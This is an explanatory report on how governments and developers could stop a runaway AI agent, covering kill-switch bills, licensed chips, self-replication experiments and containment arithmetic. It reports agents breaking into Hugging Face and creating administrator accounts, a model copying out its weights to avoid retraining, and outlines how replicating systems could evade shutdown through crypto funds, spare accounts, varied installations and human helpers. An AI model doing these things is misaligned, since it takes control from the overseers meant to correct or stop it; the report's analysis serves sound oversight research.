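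Federal officials have some power to take data centres off the grid, and they used it in 2026. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that in July the Department of Energy told East Coast sites to run on their own generators so that residents could have more power for air conditioning. In October an emergency order authorised moving large electricity users to backup power if necessary, according to *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026). The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) says the purpose was to stabilise the grid and reduce the risk of blackouts.

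These orders would be of little use against an AI system, so they are not a real counterexample to the paper's legal conclusion. Officials issued them to deal with a shortage of electricity, and they work by moving data centres onto backup generators, which keep the computers running, as the officials intended.

Texas has gone further with a law signed in June 2025, under which state regulators will decide when and how power can be cut to data centres, The Spokesman-Review reports. The law responds to forecasts that demand for electricity will outgrow supply, so if a regulator used it to stop an AI agent while electricity was plentiful, the data centre's owner would have good grounds to challenge the cut.

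PJM points out that data centres are also outside the reliability standards that bind power companies. On July 16, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write the first enforceable standards for data centres by the end of the year. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, reports that PJM is considering its own requirements. Grid operators worry about data centres disconnecting suddenly, so these rules would make them stay connected during brief faults, which is different from requiring them to shut down on command.

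Colgan and colleagues make the related complaint that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. Even if a new law gave an official full authority to order a power cut, that official would still need to know which building to cut off, whom to call there, and what to do about the generators.

### Whether officials would wait for the law

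One objection is that nobody would worry about electricity law in a real emergency. The president would give an order, utilities would obey, and lawyers would argue afterwards. Recent practice offers some support. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the second Trump administration has used powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. An administration that reads its emergency powers so broadly might well find one that covered a dangerous AI.

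Colgan and colleagues reply that their case is a lesser emergency. Break-ins at a few hundred organisations are a serious crime, but the police normally deal with serious crimes by going to a judge. Officials would also need help from utility staff, who might fear lawsuits from every other customer in the building. The coal orders required much less of companies, which only had to keep existing plants open.

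A lesser emergency can also be the early stage of a greater one. While an agent runs in a single building, cutting its power could work, but the damage may still look too small to officials to justify breaking the law. By the time the damage is large enough, the agent may have copies elsewhere, in which case cutting the power would no longer be useful. This makes the paper's focus on the middle range more persuasive than it first appears.

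The Loudoun outage suggests that, for an order to a utility, the technical obstacles are at least as serious as the legal ones, because the computers could keep running for days after even an instant, legal disconnection. Heatmap, by contrast, describes the problem as mainly legal, with technical issues as a possible complication. The law matters most for orders to people inside the building, who could stop the machines within minutes if somebody had the authority to make them.

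Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that all of this applies only to an agent that stays in one place for a while. Cutting power at the utility's line gives the agent extra time to move, because backup power keeps it running. If officials found the hypothetical 30-megawatt site and had its supply cut within a day, an agent there could still have three days to leave.

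## Built-in off switches and laws that would require them

Officials who cut the power to a data centre would rely on equipment not designed to stop an AI system. Several proposals would put a means of stopping one in place beforehand, and people call nearly all of them kill switches. The term covers a control in the developer's own software, a chip that needs a current licence to run, and a law that lets a government order a halt.

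| What people mean by "kill switch" | Who uses it | What it does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software stop | Developer | Ends the model's computation, or users' access to it | Copies on machines the developer does not control |
| Licensed chip | Regulator and chip maker | The chip stops or slows when its licence expires | Chips made without the feature; slow unless licences are short |
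| Legal power | Government | Obliges a company to stop its system | The company has no working stop, or is abroad |

A legal power is not a switch at all, since an official's order achieves nothing until somebody carries it out.

### The developer's software stop

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, lists four things a developer should be able to do: stop inference (the computation a trained model performs to produce its output), end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down.

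Ending customers' access is enough when a customer's agent is causing the trouble. It would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running in OpenAI's own tests, where only stopping inference would have worked.

### Chips that need a licence

A software stop is useful only while somebody willing to use it controls the software. Putting the control into the chip would avoid this problem, because it would no longer matter who owned the machine or what program was running on it. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, published an early report on such controls, *Secure, Governable Chips*, in 2024. The technology news site Slashdot summarised a licensing proposal from the same year, which would work roughly as follows:

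1. The manufacturer builds the chip to hold a licence, a digital certificate with a cryptographic signature.
2. A regulator decides at intervals whether to renew the licence, and the chip maker administers the renewals.
3. The chip checks that the signature is genuine and that the licence is still in date.
4. If either check fails, the chip stops working or runs more slowly.

The regulator could also change what the owner may use the chip for by updating its firmware (the software stored on the chip).

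A licensed chip stops working unless it receives a renewal, so a regulator can shut it down without sending a stop signal, and disconnecting it from the network would not keep it running for long. The drawback is the delay. If every licence lasted 30 days and renewal dates were spread evenly over the month, the chips would run for another 15 days on average after the regulator stopped renewing, and some would run for 30. By comparison, the agents that broke into Hugging Face spread through its systems in less than a day.

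Licences that lasted an hour would be fast enough, but any fault in the renewal system would then stop every licensed chip within the hour. Expiring licences are better suited to slower problems, such as a firm that ignores a court order for weeks.

Chips sold before the feature existed would lack it. A firmware update might add a licence check to some of them, but their owners could decline to install it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) cites a forecast that the computing power available for AI would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, chips made before a licensing rule took effect would supply only about a tenth of the total two years later. That might be too little to train a leading model, but running one takes far less computing power, so a runaway agent could keep running on old chips for years.

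To get around the licence check, an attacker would have to forge a licence or disable the check. Forging a licence requires the secret key that produces the signatures, which the chip maker or regulator would presumably guard closely. Disabling the check requires defeating the chip's own protections, and the chip's owner has physical access to it and can take as long as they like. A software agent can't open up a chip, so it would need to steal the key, find a flaw in the firmware or get a person to help.

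In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rated the technological readiness of controls built into chips as "low", meaning that not even working prototypes existed. They gave the same rating to location tracking by the chip itself and to methods for verifying that new chips contain the promised controls. The AI Kill Switch Act would do little to speed up the development of these technologies, because it places duties on companies that offer AI models and sets no requirements for chips.

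Barnett and colleagues rated data-centre-level controls "high", meaning no technical hurdle remained. Their examples include kill switches for the chips in a particular building. A government could therefore require a cut-off inside a known data centre now, but a chip that enforces its licence anywhere in the world has not yet been invented.

### Emergency measures without new chips

Barnett and colleagues give a separate list of emergency measures, which they describe as initial. As with cutting the power, responders would first have to find the hardware. In the optimistic case, the system has spread to a few data centres that are easy to locate and switch off. In the pessimistic case, many copies are running on home computers or on machines the system has hijacked, and finding them all may be impossible.

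Other measures would make it harder for the system to spread and gather resources. Cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms could check who their customers are, or at least that they are human. Security teams could look for weaknesses in advance, and publicity campaigns could tell people not to cooperate with a rogue AI. Identity checks work even when no one knows where the system is, but they can fail when it acts through a real customer. In Colgan and colleagues' example, the agent created its extra credentials under the billing relationship of a real firm, which would have passed any identity check.

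Barnett and colleagues also propose circuit breakers for stock markets, power grids and supply chains. A circuit breaker stops activity automatically at a preset limit and is built to be reset quickly. It could keep a failure in one part of the economy from causing others, but it would not stop the AI system. For a system that has spread across personal computers, they suggest research into more drastic options and say it is unclear whether any would work.

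### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face. The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, so at least that version was not a response to the disclosure.

The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year.

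The revenue test leaves gaps. If each new model counts as a separate system, a model released in January has no revenue from the previous year, so the company may have no duties for it until the following January. The mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' example would also be exempt, since it runs the agent for its own purposes and probably earns much less than $500 million from it. The original developer might be large enough for the bill to cover, but it could not stop the agent.

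The government could issue an order after any of these "covered incidents":

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
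- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

These incidents differ widely in severity. Ten deaths would qualify, but so would an agent hiding a failed step from its monitor, because that conceals an action even if it harms nobody. The bill also requires officials to determine that an incident "has occurred" before they issue an emergency order, so a credible warning is not enough. Because concealment counts as an incident, officials could often act before anyone was hurt, but they could also find grounds to act against almost any widely used agent.

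Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July breach began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The exclusion makes sense for a test that stays in its environment, because developers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it, but much less sense once agents have left the test and broken into another company. Officials could argue that the break-in was no longer testing and that one of the two models involved was already on sale, but they would be arguing about a definition during an emergency.

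The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. It could require any of the developer's stops, as long as the action was proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users and operators as far as practicable, and confirm its compliance to the department, which would verify it with an audit or inspection. Because the company would have to keep the weights, the model would be shut down but not neutralised, which is sensible when investigators need the evidence and the order may turn out to be a mistake.

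Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, which is a long time for anyone hoping to stop an agent while it is still in one place. If an official had learned of the Hugging Face breach 15 days after OpenAI did, the affected models would already have been stopped.

The maximum fine is $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that only just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher fine would be more than 14 times the revenue it would lose by complying. The fines might deter a company from refusing an order, but the department can impose them only after notice and the opportunity for a hearing, so they would not make a reluctant company act within the hour.

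Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when all unpassed bills lapse. If it fails, he could reintroduce it from a stronger position, because Democrats take control of the House in January and he has won the fourth-ranking post among them. Other bills on the subject include the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST write standards for controlling agents, and an AI Emergency Button Act from the Republican Tom Kean Jr., according to *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026).

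### The shutdown of June 2026

The US government had already got commercial AI models switched off without a kill-switch law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by Alan Rozenshtein, explains that Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale. The order therefore amounted to a worldwide shutdown. Rozenshtein complains that the government has enormous power over these models but no coherent legal standard for using it.

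*AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) makes a similar argument for the bill. Officials had concluded that the models' safeguards could not prevent catastrophic cyberattacks, and their only tool was a trade rule written for other purposes. Lieu objects that officials had no defined thresholds and no options between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world".

The episode weakens the claim that Washington has no way to stop a model, but it supports the narrower case for a law that sets out when officials may act and what they can order short of a full shutdown. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) think lawmakers have left these questions dangerously unclear. The Lieu–Moran bill settles who gives the order, but its thresholds are much vaguer, and it leaves the choice among options almost entirely to the official in charge.

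### The UK government's refusal

In late summer 2026, members of both houses of the British Parliament, including the Labour MP Alex Sobel, proposed a shutdown power. *Alex Sobel's amendment* to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during "an AI security or operational emergency". Unlike the American bill, the amendment would cover the data centre as well as the AI system.

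The government rejected the idea on September 11. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). The government argued that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that switching off access would do little to protect the country from superintelligent systems built in the United States. The BBC noted that the proposal can still advance, but government opposition makes it unlikely to become law.

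The government has a good point about access. If a British minister blocks an American model, its developer can go on running it, and an AI agent hosted in Virginia can still attack a hospital in Leeds. A US official can order the developer to shut the model down.

But Sobel's amendment also covers data centres, where the government's answer is weaker. A runaway agent might be running on leased machines in Britain, perhaps attacking people in other countries. Ministers could then do some good by ordering the building's staff to stop those machines, whatever happened abroad. Most of the difficulties with cutting off electricity would remain, but an explicit legal power would give the staff a reason to act. The strongest case for a British power is therefore fairly modest, and the government has not addressed it in its published reasons.

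On November 30 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four proposed guardrails, including that people can tell when an AI is going wrong "and step in". The government also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centres under its security rules and require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The announcement did not mention a shutdown power. The 24-hour deadline is much more useful for an emergency than the 15 days in the American bill, although it covers cyberattacks and not every kind of AI misbehaviour.

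### A switch as a target

Critics worry that a criminal group or hostile state could gain control of the switch and stop a model that hospitals and businesses depend on, without having to break into any of their systems. An op-ed in the Washington Examiner, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), argues that the switch would itself cause a catastrophe.

How serious this is depends on the kind of switch. Developers can already stop their own models, and an attacker with enough access to a developer's systems could presumably do so too. Under the Lieu–Moran bill, an official would send an order and the company's staff would carry it out, so the government would have no remote control of its own. An attacker could forge an order, but staff could check it with a phone call. The law would add some risk if companies responded by building one control that stops everything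 at once, because attackers would want that control most.

The objection is much stronger against licensed chips. Slashdot's summary of the 2024 proposal included a warning that criminals might exploit a badly implemented switch. One licensing system could cover millions of chips in many countries, so a single stolen key or corrupted update could affect all of them. Designers could reduce the danger by requiring several organisations to approve a change, or by having chips slow down instead of stopping. Longer licences would give engineers more time to repair a broken renewal system before chips began to fail, but they would also give a runaway agent more time before its licences expired.

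The agent might also attack the switch. The op-ed describes a scenario in which an AI changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out the people trying to stop it, but dismisses such scenarios as science fiction. OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts for themselves in July, although the company could still shut them down. This risk is a reason to protect the switch from the system it controls, but a poor reason to have no switch, because a developer without one would be no better off if an agent took over the developer's accounts.

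### The cost of a false stop

A mistaken shutdown order would harm people who had done nothing wrong. For example, if an official misread an alert, patients would be at greater risk in hospitals that relied more heavily on the model. McEachran warns that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and advises organisations to plan for one.

Lieu answers that the response is "graduated by design", with a shutdown only when milder measures would not be enough. The bill requires the department to consider such measures when it writes its rules, including slowing the model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The department must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure. However, it only has to consider these things. The action itself must be proportionate, but officials who believe they are facing a catastrophe will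 probably find a shutdown proportionate.

A company that thinks an order is mistaken has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The department then has five days to decide, and if it doesn't respond, the request counts as refused. The order stays in force during this time, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the department rejects the complaint, unless a court steps in sooner. The bill doesn't give the hospital this right of appeal, although the company must tell it about the order if practicable.

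Keeping the order in force during an appeal is hard to avoid, because an agent could do a great deal in five days. A working backup is the better protection, but the bill leaves it optional. An earlier version of the same model might serve as the backup if it does not share the fault that led to the order.

### Models the developer cannot reach

In April 2026 Anthropic told a court that it had no control over its models once they were running on military networks. As a party to the lawsuit, Anthropic had an interest in how it described its own powers, but the claim is consistent with the way armed forces keep outsiders, including software suppliers, off their classified systems.

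The Lieu–Moran bill would require a company to be able to stop inference of its covered technology, but it does not specify whether this includes copies that a customer such as the military runs. If it does, Anthropic would need a connection into military networks, which an attacker could also use. The armed forces would also be unlikely to want a supplier to be able to switch off their software during an operation. If the duty covers only the developer's own machines, an emergency order to the developer would leave the military copies running.

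Lawmakers could solve much of this by placing the duty on whoever operates the machines. The military can switch off its own computers without Anthropic's help. A law with a lower revenue threshold could have required the firm in Colgan and colleagues' example to keep a tested way to stop its agent. Neither arrangement requires the developer to have a remote connection.

This does not work for models with published weights, because anyone could be running them. The bill directs officials, when they revise its definitions, to consider how developers release their weights. Officials could use this to bring more developers under the law, but a developer still could not switch off a copy on someone else's computer.

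## Why shutdown fails once a system has copied itself or gained resources

Even if a developer never publishes its model's weights, a runaway system could copy them to other people's machines. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI could have code running elsewhere on the internet before its operators noticed it had escaped, perhaps in a hostile state's data centre or as smaller copies on stolen computers.

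The argument that shutdown would then fail has four premises:

- Copies of the system can run on machines that its operators do not control.
- The people trying to stop it do not know where all the copies are.
- A single surviving copy is enough to start again.
- The system can make copies faster than people can remove them.

If all four premises are true, shutting down any one machine, building or company achieves little. Somani and colleagues conclude more cautiously that containment may not work if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Researchers have tested copying directly, but only in the laboratory. The case for the other premises depends more on arithmetic and on experience with ordinary malware.

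The argument is about copies of the weights, each of which can run without the original. The many agents in the July incident were not such copies, because they all relied on models that OpenAI could stop.

### Tests of self-replication

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested 32 models, most of them with published weights, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They gave each model access to a second computer and told it to set up a working copy of itself there, without explaining how. Each model had ten attempts, and 11 of the 32 succeeded. Larger models did better, with the success rate rising from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion.

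The Fudan models already had access to the second computer, which removed one of the hardest steps. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary on the group's previous paper, accepted that the models had plausibly crossed a line but argued that there are several lines and that researchers need to work out which systems can cross which.

A team at Palisade Research crossed a harder threshold in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) required the agent to break into the second machine before copying anything to it, and counted a success only if the new copy answered a query. The agents built on Qwen, a family of models with published weights, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's instead.

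| Model | What it copied | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
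| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |

The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task. Refusals were common but inconsistent. The larger Qwen model refused 77 times out of 124, and GPT-5.4 refused 46 times out of 82. Refusals offer little protection once a model's weights are published, because anyone can retrain the model to stop refusing.

The targets were easy. The researchers gave each one a single simple weakness, left out the defences a real company would have, and told the agent where to find it. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore shows how well it can do the work under favourable conditions, but not whether Claude could get hold of its own weights. Still, the increase from 6% to 81% took nine months, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

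Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with one instruction and no further input. Successive copies took over machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped the experiment. With the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If each copy could try only once, a chain would get through all three about once in a thousand attempts (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001). A copy that can retry has much better odds, as long as nobody notices the failures.

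All these agents were following instructions to copy themselves. Air and colleagues distinguish this ability from the tendency to do it unprompted, for which there is less evidence. They report that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials, but only after researchers had trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The distinction matters less for anyone trying to stop the copies, because a person could give the instruction and then lose control of the result.

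### Steps that still get in the way

A system can get more computers by renting them or breaking into them. Renting requires opening an account, paying, and sometimes passing an identity check. Breaking in avoids these steps, but the system has to find a suitable machine with a weakness it can exploit, and the owner may notice.

UK AISI has tested whether AI models can rent machines to copy themselves onto, using RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks with simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible. In 2025, it found that leading models could rent cloud machines, write self-spreading programs, and copy model weights out of poorly secured systems, but struggled to pass the "know your customer" checks that financial companies use to verify customers' identities.

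UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a selection of these evaluations, and that two models had passed 60% by the summer of 2025. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing a copy on the new machine and keeping access to it for long. AISI judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

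UK AISI explains that a model that fails a necessary step in RepliBench probably cannot replicate, but one that passes every step separately may still fail to combine them. The results are also more than a year old, and at least one is out of date. Once Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a Palisade machine, it almost always installed and started the copy. Identity checks and the need for long-term access may still be obstacles, but the 2025 results are weak evidence that they stop the models of late 2026.

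Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck for a system that breaks into servers is finding ones that have the right chips, can be reached from the internet, and have a weakness the model can exploit. They did not test this step. Only a small fraction of servers on the internet have suitable chips.

### Whether large models need scarce hardware

The best reply to the whole argument is that hardware limits where a runaway system can run. An ordinary computer virus can run on almost any machine, but a large model needs expensive chips, and most of those are in data centres whose owners keep track of them. If a runaway system can only run in a few thousand known buildings, people can search them.

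The reply is right about the largest models. Even Qwen3.5-122B, which is well short of the strongest systems, has weights of about 119 gigabytes and ran on two high-end data-centre chips that cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. But the smaller Qwen3.6-27B was more successful in Palisade's tests and needed only one older chip, at $1 to $2 an hour. Air and colleagues think this model is small enough for a top consumer graphics card.

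Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, tried much cheaper hardware. Their paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, suggests that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across household devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters worked out how to run on eight of the nine types of hardware they gave it. In another experiment, they split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 TV boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, an agent would need about 43 minutes to write 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its next step.

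They also tested copying across a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used to investigate the July break-in, was the only model with published weights that completed the whole process. It reached all eight machines in four out of five trials, The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports. The machines accepted connections without a password. They were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed.

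Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that their design guaranteed success. He is right that they do not demonstrate a self-sufficient replicator. Turning off one server would have ended the spread in the network test, and a self-sufficient replicator would have no such central off switch. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge most of these limits, and their forecast is about what small models will soon be able to do. They roughly estimate that one will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate.

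Palisade's agents broke into other machines and copied their own weights across, but they needed data-centre chips. Anthropic's experiments used cheap devices, but they left out the break-in and ran the controlling model elsewhere. Neither team showed a model breaking in, copying itself and running entirely on household hardware.

The hardware reply still holds for the most capable systems, which would be the most dangerous ones. It gets weaker each year because smaller models keep catching up with older large ones. AISI estimated in December 2025 that models with openly available weights were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A runaway system also has to choose between data-centre chips, where it can think quickly but is easier to find, and a collection of TV boxes, where it is hard to find but may take most of an hour to decide what to do next.

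### Finding every copy

Air and colleagues list several traces that a running copy leaves: large file transfers, unusual use of AI chips, newly started model software, and scanning of the network for other machines. But companies that work with AI move large models and start new servers every day, so most of these signs have innocent explanations. Palisade's agents also moved the files by different methods and set up each copy slightly differently, which makes it harder to write one rule that detects them all.

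Barnett and colleagues suggest that watermarks (hidden patterns in a model's output) and software that recognises AI-written text might help to locate copies.

Defenders currently have the advantage inside a company. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the organisation's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May, which covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. The agents were notably weak at stealth and at anticipating an opponent. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible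 within months.

The July incident fits this assessment, because OpenAI stopped its agents within days once it tried. But METR's finding is about companies searching their own machines, and even there OpenAI needed ten days to find a last checkpoint. Nobody has the same access to all the machines on the internet, and many owners do not know what is running on theirs.

Even a very good search may miss a copy. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 copies and responders have a 99.9% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all of them is then about 37%.

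- Chance of finding all 1,000: 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%
- Expected number of copies missed: 1,000 × 0.001 = 1

To have a 99% chance of finding them all, responders would need to have no more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing each copy. With ten copies, the original 99.9% chance of finding each one would be enough, since 0.999¹⁰ is about 99%. Acting while there are few copies therefore helps more than any realistic improvement in the search.

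Assuming independence can make the estimated chance of removing every copy too low or too high. If every copy reports to the same server, responders might find all 1,000 at once by seizing it. If 50 of the copies are in a country that refuses to cooperate, the chance of removing all of them is close to zero, however good the search is elsewhere. Responders should look for whatever the copies have in common before removing them one at a time.

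### Copying against removal

A single surviving copy can undo a shutdown by multiplying. If the number of copies doubles every day, one copy becomes 1,024 in ten days. Responders can reduce that number only by removing copies faster than the system makes them.

Suppose that the number of copies doubles each day and responders then remove a fixed share of them. Again, the numbers are illustrative.

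| Share removed each day | Copies after ten days, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 40% | About 6,200 |
| 50% | 1,000 |
| 60% | About 110 |
| 90% | Probably none; the expected number falls below one on day five |

A small difference in the removal rate decides whether the outbreak grows or dies out. At 60%, the number of copies falls, but responders would need about a month to get from 1,000 copies to the last one, and probably longer in practice because they would remove the easiest copies to find first.

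Real copying speeds are very uncertain. In Palisade's tests, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes when a vulnerable target was already available. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to take days to double. Air and colleagues compare their own figure with the median time companies take to detect an intrusion, which a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant put at ten days. If the number of copies doubled daily, one copy would become about a thousand by the time a typical victim detected the intrusion.

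These speeds cannot last, though, because the system would run out of machines. If it doubled every hour for ten days, it would have more copies than there are atoms in the Earth. For a model that needs data-centre chips, the number of vulnerable servers may matter much more than the time each copy takes. Responders can reduce that number by fixing the weakness the system exploits, which protects machines they have never inspected.

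One surviving copy may also not be enough to restart the spread, because it may crash, run out of money or lose its machine to responders before it reproduces. Suppose a running copy is always twice as likely to copy itself as to disappear. In the standard model, the chance that a single copy's line dies out is the removal rate divided by the copying rate, which here is one half. With ten survivors, the chance that all the lines die out is about one in a thousand. Responders who missed one copy out of 1,000 would therefore still have a fair chance of success, but if they missed ten, they would almost certainly have to start again.

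### Money, accounts and human helpers

A system can survive a shutdown by copying itself. Even with only one copy, it can acquire resources that make particular responses less effective.

Money helps a runaway system survive the loss of a machine or a building. When responders shut down one server, the system can pay for another somewhere else. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on whether such systems are feasible, describes an agent that earns income, receives it in a cryptocurrency wallet it controls, and uses it to pay for computing power and storage. Once its savings reach a certain level, it pays for a copy of itself. According to the paper, survival then depends on the line of copies rather than on any single copy.

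A bank can freeze an ordinary account, but it has no control over a cryptocurrency wallet whose secret key only the agent holds. To buy computing power, the agent still needs companies that accept cryptocurrency, and identity checks at those companies could stop it.

Paying for machines is also a slow way to multiply. Air and colleagues give a price of $1 to $2 an hour for the smaller Qwen model's chip, so one copy costs $24 to $48 a day and 1,000 copies cost $24,000 to $48,000. A system that rented all its machines would have to double its income every day to double its copies every day. Stolen money could cover the rent for a while, but large thefts attract attention.

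A system with accounts at several companies is harder to isolate by revoking its credentials. If an agent has accounts with five cloud companies, cancelling one leaves four, and to each company the agent looks like a customer who pays on time. Responders need to persuade five legal departments, possibly in several countries, and meanwhile the agent can open a sixth account or take over somebody else's. Revocation works best when responders cancel all known accounts at once, since cancelling them one by one gives the agent time to replace them.

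Human helpers can get a system past measures it could not defeat alone. A helper can pass an identity check in their own name, turn a server back on after the police leave, or keep the weights on a disk in a drawer. Some might do it for pay without knowing whom they were working for, and others out of sympathy for the system. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system could use deception or persuasion to resist removal, so the people guarding it could become its helpers too.

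A government would be the most useful helper. If a state sheltered a copy in one of its own data centres, other countries' court orders and orders to utilities would have no effect there, and the dispute would become one between governments. The location might be well known, so better detection would not help.

These resources are most dangerous in combination, because each makes up for something another lacks. A system with money can pay people to open accounts, then use those accounts to get access to machines. But every payment and new customer account leaves a record that an investigator can trace. A copy that stays on one stolen machine and spends nothing would avoid leaving these records.

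### The campaign against Conficker

Defenders have fought self-spreading software for decades, and the Conficker worm shows how long it can take to remove the last copies. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without human help. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed the month before, but many people had not installed the fix.

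By January 2009, the worm had infected an estimated 9 million to 15 million computers. Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed a joint group to fight it. In mid-2011, Microsoft's security products were still detecting the worm on about 1.7 million computers. In 2015, nearly seven years after defenders had a patch for the flaw and software to remove the worm, an estimated 400,000 computers were still infected. These counts used different methods, so the decline is only approximate.

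The defenders were more successful at limiting what those copies could do. Each infected machine regularly checked a list of internet addresses for instructions. The group predicted the lists and registered or blocked the addresses before the worm's creators could use them. The creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 possible addresses a day instead of 250, which forced the group to coordinate with address registries in more than a hundred countries and territories. Most of the infected computers stayed infected, but their owners saw little of the damage many people had feared.

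The Conficker case shows that defenders can contain a threat without removing every copy, but the method that worked best on the worm might not work on an AI system. Conficker could do little new without instructions from its creators. An agent that carries its own weights can decide what to do next by itself, so cutting it off from a central server may not make it harmless.

Conficker's copies also came in only a few versions, so a single removal tool worked on millions of machines. Zhou and Freeman point out that an AI replicator, unlike ordinary malware, could work out how to use devices it had never encountered. The variation among Palisade's copies suggests that defenders might need to recognise many different installations.

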